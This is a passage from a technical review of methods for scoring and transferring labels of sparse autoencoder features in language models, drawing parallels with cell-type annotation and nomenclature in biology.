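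The invented features from the previous section show how a better label raises the score. Algebra made up 80% of the texts that fire feature A and 20% of those that fire feature B. If the same shares hold for texts that fire only one of the two, and the judge uses the label "plural nouns, mostly in algebra" to rate all algebra texts equally high and all others equally low, A's text ranks higher in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and ties in 32%. Counting ties as half, the pairwise score is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, up from 0.50 with the old label. B's label, "plural nouns in scientific writing, rarely in code", scores lower against feature C. If the judge's ratings depend only on whether a text is code, which makes up 5% of B's texts and 40% of C's, the score is 0.68.

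McCann suggests eight neighbours with four pairs each, and estimates that this would cost about 32 times as much as a single detection score. This estimate seems to count a detection score as one judgement. Paulo and colleagues used 200 texts for each detection score, while the 32 pairs contain only 64, so McCann's version could be cheaper. But four pairs per neighbour give a very rough result. It would be better to take 20 texts from each side and compare every $t^+$ with every $t^-$, which gives 400 comparisons from 40 judgements. Eight neighbours would need 320 judgements. Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model costs $588 per 100,000 features at 100 texts each, so at the same rate this version would cost about $1,900 per 100,000 features.

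McCann did not run the score with a judge, and nobody else appears to have published results from it.

Choosing neighbours by Jaccard similarity can miss important rivals, because it only finds features that fire on the same texts. A feature for plurals in algebra and another for plurals in biology might never fire on the same text. Their similarity would then be zero, and the test would leave out the rival that matters most. McCann mentions other ways to choose neighbours, such as label embeddings and decoder directions, and conjectures that the ranking of labels would be fairly stable, but has not checked. An auditor should at least add features with the same or nearly the same label to the list. Some pairs will have no suitable texts, because every text that fires $f$ also fires $g$. The catalogue should list those pairs as untested, since leaving them out would raise the average.

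### Dividing by the number of features that share the label

McCann also proposes a correction that needs no new judgements. It divides the detection score by the number of features with the same label. A "plural nouns" feature that has a detection score of 0.95 and shares its label with 100 others would drop to 0.95 ÷ 101, or about 0.009.

The correction penalises true duplicates as heavily as careless labels. If an SAE has split one concept arbitrarily between two features, the same label is right for both, but neither can score above 0.5. A meaningless but unique label would also score about 0.5, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. McCann accepts that some repetition is benign, for instance when a model represents one concept in several layers, and leaves distinguishing it from careless repetition to later work.

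Like descriptive resolution, the correction is easy to defeat by numbering the labels, which would make each one unique and restore every score in full. A catalogue would do better to print both the detection score and the group size. Readers could then see that a label is accurate and that 101 features share it, which they can't tell from a single score of 0.009.

### A test with similar features

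An appendix to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports the closest thing to a discrimination score that anyone has measured. The test covered labels for 100 randomly chosen features per SAE, using SAEs from eight language models. One language model wrote the labels and another judged them, and then the two swapped roles. The judge rated up to 50 texts that fired the feature against two sets that did not. One set was random. Each text in the other set fired another feature with a similar decoder direction.

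The results are AUROC values (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen firing text above a randomly chosen non-firing one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff between yes and no.

| Model | Explainer | Random non-firing texts | Texts that fire a similar feature |
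|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Qwen | 0.832 | 0.708 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Mistral | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen | 0.819 | 0.675 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Qwen | 0.833 | 0.675 |
| GPT-2 | Mistral | 0.714 | 0.672 |

On Gemma 2 2B, with Qwen explaining, the judge put the wrong text first in about 17% of pairs with a random text and 29% of pairs with a harder text, one that fires a similar feature. AUROC was lower with the harder texts for all eight models in both arrangements, and the last two rows of the table show the largest and smallest drops. On Llama, Qwen's labels scored higher than Mistral's against random texts but lower against the harder ones.

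Labels that fit several features would produce such a drop, but there are other possible causes:

- The judge may find similar texts hard to rank even when the label is good.
- The feature may be unreliable, so that a text fits its label perfectly and still doesn't fire it.
- The two features may be an arbitrary split, with no difference for a label to describe.
- The judge saw at most 32 tokens before the one in question, which may have cut off the context that distinguishes the features.

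The test also differs from McCann's in that it pools the texts from all similar features and doesn't require the neighbour to be silent on the firing texts. The paper reports only averages, from one training run per model. The drop is convincing because it appears in all 16 comparisons, but its size may not carry over to larger dictionaries, where neighbouring features could be more alike.

One proposed way to narrow down the causes is to give the judge the neighbour's label with the same texts. Suppose A's label ranks A's texts above B's 70% of the time. If B's label does so only 30% of the time, the two labels contain information about the difference between A and B. If B's label also does so 70% of the time, A's label is no better than B's at picking out A. Most of the judge's weaknesses would affect both results.

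### Why to report the worst pair

An average score over neighbours can hide the neighbour that a reader is most likely to confuse with the target. If a label has pairwise scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.50, the average is 0.81, which looks good, but the label can't separate the feature from its fourth neighbour at all. The problem gets worse with more neighbours. Seven scores of 0.95 and one of 0.50 average 0.89.

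Marker gene scores have the same weakness. A gene that a cluster shares fully with one of 74 others can still have a binary expression score of 0.99, because the score is an average over all the others. A feature catalogue should therefore report the lowest pairwise score next to the average and name the feature that produced that lowest score. MetaNeighbor, a program that matches cell clusters between datasets, similarly tests one cluster against its best rival.

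The lowest score is more sensitive to chance than the average. With McCann's four pairs per neighbour, a label whose true accuracy is 90% against each of eight neighbours would have a 35% chance of scoring 0.50 or less against at least one. The auditor should use more texts, then retest the lowest-scoring neighbour on texts that were not used to select it. Otherwise the reported minimum will tend to be too low.

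Repeated samples would also show how stable a score is. In another example from *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, five samples of texts led to nearly identical labels about algebraic equations. Their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while their detection scores stayed at 0.65. A difference between the scores of two labels means little if a new sample of texts could reverse it.

### Writing new texts to fire the feature

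The tests described so far use existing texts. In a sensitivity test, a language model writes new texts that fit the label, and the researcher checks whether they activate the feature.

He and colleagues ran this test on two layers in each of three language models. Texts written from Neuronpedia's default labels fired the feature between 16% and 38% of the time, depending on the model and layer. For SAEExplainer's labels, the range was 27% to 58%. In one failure, GPT-5 had labelled a feature that fires on the word "Hates" in film titles as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". "Hates" fits that label, but an ordinary sentence with "checks", "signs" and "sends" didn't fire the feature.

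A low result can mean that the label is wrong or that the feature is erratic. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features without using labels. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 excerpts that activated a feature and asked it to write ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

They applied this to an SAE with about a million features from Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Human raters, who didn't know where each text came from, judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. The quality of the new texts therefore doesn't explain the low sensitivity.

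So about 6% of the features with high scores are erratic. But Tian and colleagues had to leave out 79% of the features they sampled, because those features fired too rarely or stopped firing when the text was shortened. The remaining features may be simpler than average. Tian and colleagues also found that sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow, which feature absorption could help explain.

Running both tests helps an annotator decide what to fix. If texts based on real examples activate the feature but texts based on the label don't, the label needs rewriting. If neither kind activates it, a better label may not help, and the catalogue should include a warning that the feature misses cases that seem to fit.

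A label can pass a sensitivity test without picking out its feature, because the texts written to fit the label might activate 50 other features just as often. This is easy to check, since the SAE computes all its features for every text. The researcher could rank all the features by how much more often each one fires on these texts than on ordinary ones. If the target feature comes first by a clear margin, the label picks it out. If three others do equally well, the catalogue can list them as rivals. Nobody appears to have tested a catalogue this way, so this is also a proposal.

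Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat concepts as sets of data points and show that this reverse search, for the unit that represents a concept, need not agree with ordinary labelling, which looks for the concept that describes a unit. For example, "HTML tags" might be the best short description of the superscript feature even though a more general feature is the best match for "HTML tags".

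### Baselines for a high score

A label's score is hard to interpret unless we know what a bad label, or no label, would score on the same test. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia. In fuzzing, the judge sees a text with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. The texts on which the feature fired were 17 tokens long and cut so that the strongest activation usually fell in the middle. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

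Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks on non-firing texts were instead placed at random, the rule would score 0.880, still slightly above the language models. The language models rarely repeated the rule's few mistakes, so they probably weren't relying on the position of the marks. The result is still a good reason to change how researchers build the tests. Chen recommends reporting the best score a rule can get without the label, along with the score from shuffled labels. On texts cut at random positions, one judge's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

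Shuffled labels are an easy baseline to beat, because a random label usually concerns a different subject. A neighbouring unit's label is harder to beat and more useful for testing whether a label identifies its unit.

Faults in a test can also make good labels look bad. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested 20 features from a protein structure model that were already known to respond to particular amino acids. The judge's accuracy was 0.17, no better than guessing, because its output was limited to 16 tokens and the software misread its answers. With a limit of 512 tokens, accuracy rose to 0.97. A discrimination test should include some pairs with an obvious difference, to check that the judge can find it.

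A different kind of baseline replaces the language model under study with one that has random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the activations of randomised Pythia models and labelled the features as usual. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the fuzzing scores were close to those from trained models. Scores fell nearly to chance in a control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, so that the vectors no longer identified the word.

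One possible explanation is that a network with random weights still responds consistently to the same word, so an SAE can find features that fire on that word, and a label such as "the word 'return'" predicts them well. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks did tend to fire on one or a few tokens, while features in later layers of trained models fired on a wider range.

This matters more for whether a feature is worth labelling than for whether its label distinguishes it from other features. The label "the word 'return'" might well be true of only one feature in a random network's catalogue. A high discrimination score would show that the label is specific, but the feature might still reflect nothing the model learned in training.

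Other measures distinguish trained features from random ones more clearly. Paulo and colleagues found that labels for a feature's effects on the output scored significantly higher for a trained SAE than for one with random weights. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in vision models with their own measure, while several older measures barely changed or even rose when the SAE was untrained. Both studies randomised the SAE but left the underlying model intact, so they don't show that their measures would pass Heap and colleagues' test.

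Klotz and colleagues used pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain breast and the same bird with a spotted one. They matched features to attributes that people had annotated, then checked whether the features for "spotted" switched on when the spots appeared. The response was close to zero with untrained SAEs.

An annotator could adapt this to text by changing only the property that is supposed to separate two features. For the labels "plural nouns, mostly in algebra" and "plural nouns in scientific writing", the test sentences might be "The roots in this table are negative", placed after a short passage on algebra, and "The samples in this table are negative", placed after a short passage of scientific writing. Both sentences have a plural noun in the same position, so a feature that fires equally on both is not responding to the difference between the labels.

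## Matching units to a reference and transferring labels

If someone has already annotated an atlas of the same tissue, biologists can label a new dataset by finding the atlas cells that most resemble each new cell and copying their labels. Matching can also show whether a cluster appears in several laboratories' data, which would make it less likely to be an accident of one clustering run.

Someone labelling features could do the same after training a second SAE on a model that already has a labelled catalogue. How well this works depends on how many features in one SAE have a counterpart in the other.

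### Letting the nearest neighbours vote

Placing new data in the coordinates of an annotated dataset is called reference mapping, and copying the labels is called label transfer. A typical procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers annotate a reference dataset and compress its gene expression into a smaller set of coordinates.
2. They place the new cells in the same coordinates, using the same genes and correcting for technical differences between laboratories.
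3. For each new cell, they find a fixed number of nearest reference cells.
4. Each of these neighbours counts as a vote for its own label. The label with the most votes wins, and its share of the votes is a measure of confidence.

Suppose that a new cell comes from the motor cortex, and that the reference divides one kind of neuron, the layer 6 corticothalamic neuron (L6 CT), into the subtypes L6 CT_1 and L6 CT_2. The 30 nearest reference cells vote as follows:

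| Possible label | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| L6 CT_1 | 18 | 0.60 |
| L6 CT_2 | 10 | 0.33 |
| Something else | 2 | 0.07 |
| L6 CT, the parent of both subtypes | 28 | 0.93 |

With a cutoff of 0.80, the annotator should label the cell L6 CT, because its neighbours agree on the parent type but not on the subtype.

The parent name carries little risk of error because it is less specific, but it is also true of every cell in the other subtype. Someone who often falls back on parent names will make fewer mistakes and produce more shared labels.

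The share of votes depends partly on what the reference contains, so it is not a probability. If the reference has only eight cells of a rare type, the correct label for a new cell of that type can get at most 8 of the 30 votes, or 0.27, however closely the cell matches. The annotator can measure how often labels with a share of 0.60 are correct by setting aside some reference cells and predicting their labels from the rest.

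### Cell types that are missing from the reference

Label transfer can fail badly when a new cell's type is missing from the reference. Every cell has 30 nearest neighbours, even if all of them are far away. If all 30 belong to one type, that type gets a share of 1.00 and the cell gets the wrong label. Raising the cutoff would not help, because the votes measure only the support for each known type relative to the others.

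Zhang, Aevermann and colleagues (2020), in *FR-Match*, tested several methods on this problem, using 15 clusters from the top layer of the human cortex. They used half the cells as the reference and the other half as new data, then deleted one cluster from the reference. A good method should leave the new cells from that cluster unassigned. When they deleted a cluster of "rosehip" neurons, their own method did this, but the others assigned some or most of those cells to a similar cluster. The version of Seurat they tested could not leave a cell unassigned, and its results got worse as they deleted more clusters.

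The usual remedy is to add a second threshold for how closely the cell must resemble something in the reference. A simple version would reject a cell if its neighbours in the reference are much farther away than reference cells normally are from each other. A strict threshold will also reject damaged or diseased cells of known types, but loosening it will let in cells of new types. An annotator can choose a threshold by repeating the deletion test with each reference type in turn.

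### Four ways to transfer a label

Azimuth, CellTypist, popV and FR-Match differ in what they compare and how they express doubt:

| Tool | What it labels | Where the label comes from | How it expresses doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azimuth | Single cells | Similar cells in the reference | One score for the label, another for how well the reference represents the cell |
| CellTypist | Single cells | A classifier trained on the reference, which gives a probability for each type | An optional setting leaves a cell unassigned if no type reaches a set probability |
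| popV | Single cells | A vote among several annotation methods | The number of methods that agree |
| FR-Match | Whole clusters | A statistical test of whether two clusters mix | A cluster stays unassigned if it matches nothing |

Azimuth scores confidence in a cell's label separately from how well the reference represents the cell. A cell of a new type might score high on the first, because its neighbours have the same label, but low on the second.

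Disagreement among popV's methods is more informative than agreement, because the methods all learned from the same reference and may all make the same mistake. A person should inspect the cells they disagree about.

FR-Match compares whole clusters, so noise in individual cells matters less. It uses only the reference's marker genes, which Zhang and colleagues chose with NS-Forest. For each pair of new and reference clusters, it builds a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the cells. It then cuts every link between a new cell and a reference cell and counts the pieces that remain.

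If the two clusters are far apart, a single link joins them and cutting it leaves two pieces. If they are thoroughly mixed, many links join cells from different clusters. With $m$ new cells and $n$ reference cells mixed at random, the expected number of pieces is

$$\frac{2mn}{m+n}+1.$$

For two clusters of 20 cells each, the expected count is 21 if the clusters don't differ. FR-Match converts the observed count into a p-value, and a count far below 21 is evidence that the clusters differ.

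When every cluster had a counterpart, FR-Match's median accuracy was about 0.98, compared with about 0.95 for the next best methods. These figures are less impressive than they look because only 15 of the 225 possible pairs of clusters were true matches, so a program that never reported a match would be about 93% accurate. The deletion test is better evidence for FR-Match, although FR-Match's own developers ran it.

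FR-Match can also reveal bad clustering. If one new cluster matches two reference clusters, either the new cluster is too broad or the reference is divided too finely.

### Reconciling labels from many datasets

A type that appears in only one dataset is a poor choice for a reference. MetaNeighbor tests whether a type replicates by taking a cluster from one dataset and ranking the cells in another by their similarity to it. If the type replicates, the cells in the matching cluster should rank highest. The score is an AUROC, as it is in the tests of feature labels that use similar texts.

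The AUROC depends on which other cells are in the ranking. If the second dataset is mostly glia, which are not neurons, almost any cluster of neurons will score close to 1. MetaNeighbor's one-against-best test instead ranks only the cells of the two most similar clusters. Suppose the test compares L6 CT_1 cells from one laboratory with two L6 CT clusters from another. An AUROC of 0.93 would be good evidence that the subtype replicates, but 0.55 would suggest that only the parent type does. A cluster that passes can take the reference's name as its aligned name.

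Often the datasets also have conflicting labels. The Human Lung Cell Atlas, published in 2023, combines 49 datasets with about 2.4 million cells from 486 people, and the original studies had used different names and levels of detail. Its builders started with a core of 14 datasets from 107 people and went through roughly these steps:

1. They translated each study's labels into one hierarchy with five levels.
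2. They placed all the cells in shared coordinates and clustered them again.
3. They measured how much the original labels disagreed within each new cluster.
4. Experts inspected the clusters and agreed on new labels.
5. The builders mapped the other 35 datasets onto the finished core.

Their measure of disagreement was entropy, which is 0 if all the cells in a cluster had the same original label. If three quarters of the cells had one label and a quarter had another, it is

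$$-\tfrac34\log_2\tfrac34-\tfrac14\log_2\tfrac14=0.81\text{ bits}.$$

Without the first step, "AT2" and "alveolar type 2 cell" would count as a disagreement. After the translation, most of the remaining disagreements are about the cells themselves.

### What could serve as a reference for features

Cells can be matched to a reference because both datasets measure the same genes. Similarly, two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model have decoder directions that are lists of numbers over the same activation coordinates, so a researcher can compare any two features by the cosine similarity of their directions. The simplest reference is the same kind of SAE trained again with a different random seed, which sets the SAE's initial weights.

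Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how many features survive this change. They paired the features of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize total similarity, once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder weights. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

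Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Smaller SAEs trained on Pythia 160M shared 42%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but that researchers should not treat its features as a universal list.

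Their examples include a pair of labels with a cosine of 0.97, both describing adverbs of frequency such as "often". In a pair with a cosine of 0.10, one feature responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while the other had a vague label about characters inside longer words. These examples show why an annotator shouldn't copy a label across every pair. One-to-one pairing assigns each feature a partner even if nothing suitable exists, just as some cell annotation tools assign every cell a known type. The examples don't show how often labels agree, because they were picked partly for their scores.

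The Supreme Court label had a detection score of 0.865, so a feature without a counterpart can still have an accurate label.

### Why estimates of stability differ

Other studies have found that more than half of an SAE's features recur in other SAEs trained on the same model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a close match. About 52% of the features had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% had a match in at most 5%. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared three SAEs trained on Pythia 70M and found that 64% of the features in one had a match in both of the others.

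| Study | Model | Features per SAE | Requirement | Share of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder match in one other run | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder match in one other run | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder match in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | Decoder match in both of two other runs | 64% |

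The share falls as the dictionary grows. The models and requirements also differ between rows, but Paulo and Belrose found the same trend when they changed only the size of the dictionary. Other settings can matter more. When Lim and colleagues allowed 256 active features per token instead of 64, only 3.4% of the features were stable, partly because most features in that SAE hardly ever fired.

In all three studies, every run used the training data in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes features easier to match, so the figures could be lower for two catalogues from separate teams.

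Leask and colleagues argue that SAE features have problems beyond instability between seeds. A canonical set of features would be unique, complete and atomic (no feature could be divided into simpler ones). Their transfers between SAEs of different sizes showed that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. To test whether features were atomic, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It split a feature for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

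Together, these results are strong evidence against a single correct list of features, but label transfer doesn't require one. The Human Lung Cell Atlas is an agreed baseline rather than a final list of cell types, and biologists can use it as long as new cells have counterparts in it. Similarly, a feature that replaces one in a smaller SAE could take over its label, but a feature that adds something new needs its own.

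### Edits that survive a change of seed

Features that researchers select for a purpose can be much more stable than average. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes an experiment on subject–verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B. The experiment started with the 50 features whose removal most damaged the model's predictions, and used five of them that could switch its prediction between "is" and "are". The edit copied the activations of those five features from a sentence whose subject had changed between singular and plural. An edit succeeded if the verb switched, and if the verb stayed the same when the activations came from a sentence where only some other noun had changed.

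The edit succeeded 64.8% of the time, and 64.5% of the time when each of the five features was replaced with the most similar one in an SAE trained from another seed. Edits using randomly chosen features never succeeded, before or after matching.

This experiment is good evidence that the relevant features exist in both SAEs, but it covers very few features. A single feature was enough for a success rate of 64.5% in the original SAE, and the other four added almost nothing. The result shows that a feature for grammatical number can be found again, which is consistent with the finding that most features in a large dictionary cannot be.

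Important features aren't necessarily stable across runs, either. In GPT-2 and four other models, an average of at least 43 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. In these models, one direction accounts for most of the variation in the activations, and each SAE reconstructs that direction from a different set of features. When the ranking excluded features aligned with this direction, 77.5% of GPT-2's top 50 had a match. An annotator should therefore check for this alignment before assuming that an important feature has a counterpart.

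### When two features are close enough

A cosine similarity of 0.7 is a common cutoff for matching features, but two features that meet it can still have different effects on the model. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature, recorded how the model's output changed, then did the same with its match from another seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from removing the first feature.

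The share of pairs that passed was 12%, 41% or 70%, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. When Li shuffled the matches, no pairs passed. In the 12% setting, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7.

Li also gives a cheaper measure that compares what the two features add to the activations at their own layer. Its error is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho.$$

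Here $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ measures how closely the two features' activations agree across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. A pair passes if its error is no more than 0.25. If two features have identical activations, $\rho$ and $r$ are both 1. If their directions have a cosine of 0.7, the error is 2 − 1.4 = 0.6, so the pair fails; it would need a cosine of at least 0.875 to pass. On the first set of test images, this measure correctly predicted the result of the full test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

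A cosine of 0.7 may still be enough for a broad label. Li tried to name features after object categories in the images, such as "dog", and checked whether matched features had the same name. This failed for more than nine in ten features. Among pairs in which both features had names, the names agreed in all 201 that had passed the removal test and in 29 of the 30 that had failed it. Li considers this too little data to draw a conclusion, and the easily named features are probably not typical. But the pattern is similar to the one with L6 CT cells, where a match was too weak for the subtype and strong enough for the parent.

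### Matching across layers, models and dictionaries

Features from different layers are harder to compare, because the model may represent the same concept in a different direction at each layer. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) represents each feature by the set of activation vectors on which it fires, giving more weight to those where it fires strongly. It then projects these sets into a shared space and measures how far the points in one set would have to move to match the other. Features from different layers should still have separate entries, even when they match closely.

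A researcher could compare features from two models by running both on the same texts and correlating the activations. This works only if the models' tokens can be lined up. A match would show that the features fire in the same places in the text, but they could still affect each model's output differently.

Using the same random seed or starting directions for different SAEs can also make matches look better than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used collection. They suspect that earlier success in matching its features across layers depended on this. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found a similar effect in "archetypal" SAEs, which are designed to make features more stable. When every run started from the same directions, ordinary SAEs became even more stable than archetypal ones.

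Matches between SAEs with the same starting point are therefore weak evidence that the features exist apart from the training run. A shared starting point could still help someone maintaining a catalogue, because retraining an SAE from the old directions might preserve more of the labels. Nobody appears to have tested this on labels.

Sometimes a feature corresponds to a mixture of several features in the other SAE. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tried to reconstruct attribution graphs, which record how much each feature contributes to a result, using features from another seed. Matching each feature to a single counterpart gave a score of 0.22, while matching it to a mixture of a few gave 0.57.

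Li found much less benefit from mixtures. In the most favourable setting, using a weighted sum of all the features in the other SAE raised the number of passing pairs from 1,790 to only 1,852. The two results are compatible because the graph score counts partial reconstruction, while Li's test requires a near copy. In either case, a mixture gives the annotator no single feature to copy a label from.

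Gerasimov and colleagues offer an explanation for mixtures. Individual unstable features rarely recur across runs, but together the unstable features of one run cover nearly the same region of activation space as those of another. Suppose one SAE has two features at right angles, and a second SAE covers the same plane with two features rotated by 45 degrees. One of the second SAE's features then lies halfway between the first SAE's two features and has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Both matches pass the 0.7 cutoff, and there is no reason to prefer either label.

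### Building a stable reference

Researchers can build a reference from the features that recur in nearly every run. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 most likely to recur. After a little more training, the SAE built from these features reconstructed the model's activations almost as accurately as an ordinary one.

This pooled dictionary is the closest counterpart to the core of the lung atlas. A team could label it once and use it as a reference for later SAEs on the same layer. They could also measure disagreement as the atlas does, by labelling each feature's matches separately in several runs. If the labels disagree, either the explainer is unreliable or the features are not true matches. Nobody appears to have built a labelled reference this way.

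Training several SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues looked for signs of stability in a single run. They predicted stability from six simple statistics with an AUROC of 0.87. The best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Crowded features recurred more often than isolated ones, although they had expected isolated features to be the most stable.

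Crowded features are the most likely to have a counterpart, but they probably also have the most neighbours with similar labels, so a small matching error could give a feature its neighbour's label. Activations usually show which match is right. Across the test tokens, the median correlation between a stable feature and its best match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for its second-best match.

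### Which labels to transfer

For two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model, these findings suggest the following procedure, which is a proposal:

1. For each new feature, find the reference features with the most similar encoder weights and decoder directions.
2. Run both SAEs on the same texts and calculate how strongly the new feature's activations correlate with those of each candidate.
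3. Compare the best candidate with the second best, as MetaNeighbor does.
4. Copy the full label, copy only the part that the best candidates have in common, or record "no match".

Here are three invented features:

| New feature | Best candidate | Second best | Label to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Plural nouns, mostly in algebra (0.91) | Plural nouns in scientific writing (0.05) | Plural nouns, mostly in algebra |
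| Q | Plural nouns, mostly in algebra (0.56) | Plural nouns in scientific writing (0.52) | Plural nouns |
| R | Plural nouns in scientific writing (0.11) | Past-tense verbs (0.08) | No match |

The numbers in brackets are correlations between activations. As with the L6 CT cell, the evidence for Q supports the parent but neither subtype. Q's label is likely to be accurate, but Q now belongs to another group of features labelled "plural nouns", so an annotator still has to find out how Q differs from the others.

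Correlated activations are enough to transfer a label that describes which texts activate a feature. A label that describes a feature's effects, such as "promotes plural verbs", needs more evidence, because two features can activate on the same tokens and change the output in different ways. Before transferring such a label, the annotator should check, as Li did, that removing each feature changes the output in a similar way.

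Even a good match only shows that the copied label probably describes the new feature. "Plural nouns, mostly in algebra" might identify a single feature in the reference, but the new SAE could contain two such features. If both match the same reference feature and take its label, the label won't distinguish them. The annotator should therefore repeat the discrimination test against the feature's neighbours in the new catalogue. As with FR-Match, several matches to one reference unit are also a warning that the new SAE may have divided a concept too finely.

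"No match" is the right entry if no candidate fires on the same texts, or if the feature corresponds only to a mixture of candidates. The entry should name the reference and the cutoff, because a feature with no match in one SAE may have a match in another.

A feature without a match can still be meaningful. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* tested a stability cutoff on features of a protein structure model. The cutoff would have discarded four features that respond to zinc-binding sites and one that responds to a short sequence found in kinases, a family of enzymes. Annotations of real proteins supported all five labels. The kinase feature fired on 9 of the 23 occurrences of the sequence and nowhere else in the proteins that contained it.

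An annotator with limited time can still leave unmatched features until last. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features contributed much less to the model's predictions and more often responded to word fragments. For unmatched features that do matter, the annotator has to write new labels from their activations and effects.

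## Giving each unit an identifier and a name

People use the same label to refer to a unit, to learn what it does, and to find matching units in other catalogues. These purposes conflict. A description should change when somebody finds a mistake in it, but a reference should stay the same. Matching units in different catalogues need a common name, which then can't identify just one of them. Brain researchers have dealt with this by giving each cell cluster several names and codes, each with its own purpose.

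### The Common Cell type Nomenclature

In 2020 Miller and colleagues proposed the Common Cell type Nomenclature (CCN), a system for tracking clusters across studies. An analyst first clusters the cells, and the output of one algorithm on one dataset is called a *taxonomy*. The analyst then uses the CCN to give identifiers and names to the taxonomy and to its *cell sets*. A cell set can be a single cluster, a group of related clusters, or any other group of cells worth tracking, such as all the cells from one donor. The CCN does not provide a way to find clusters or to match them.

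| Field | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy identifier | Refers to one clustering of one dataset | CCN201908210 |
| Accession identifier | Refers to one cell set in one taxonomy | CS201908210_154 |
| Preferred alias | The main name for readers, which can be blank | Inh L1-2 PAX6 CDH12 |
| Additional aliases | Any other names in use | Rosehip |
| Aligned alias | Links matching cell sets in different taxonomies, with at most one per set | L2/3 IT 4 |
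| Assignee and citation | Show who assigned an alias and from what source | A person's name and a permanent link to a paper |

The first eight digits of a taxonomy identifier are a date, and the last is a counter. For example, CCN201908210 has the date 21 August 2019, and a joint analysis of mouse and human cells with the same date is CCN201908211. A public database lists the taxonomy identifiers already in use, to prevent duplicates. Each cell set's accession identifier includes its taxonomy's number, which makes it unique across all taxonomies. The accession identifier contains no information about genes or location, so no discovery about the cells can make it wrong.

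Miller and colleagues took the design from genetics. Geneticists need to record each sequencing result separately, but they also want a single reference to compare results with. GENCODE, a catalogue of genes, tracks transcripts (the RNA copies of genes) from one version of the reference genome to the next, and accession identifiers do a similar job for cell sets. Miller and colleagues liken the aligned alias to a gene symbol such as *PVALB*. The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee sets the standard for human gene symbols, but the CCN had no governing body in 2020. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this shortcoming, since somebody has to decide which taxonomy serves as the reference and how often to update it.

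### An example from the human cortex

Miller and colleagues demonstrate the CCN on the cell types of the human middle temporal gyrus. Their names already followed a fixed pattern: the broad class of cell, the layers of the cortex where it is found, a canonical marker gene and sometimes a more specific marker. In "Inh L1-2 PAX6 CDH12", "Inh" means an inhibitory neuron, "L1-2" means layers 1 and 2, *PAX6* is the canonical marker and *CDH12* is the more specific one.

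The procedure has four main steps:

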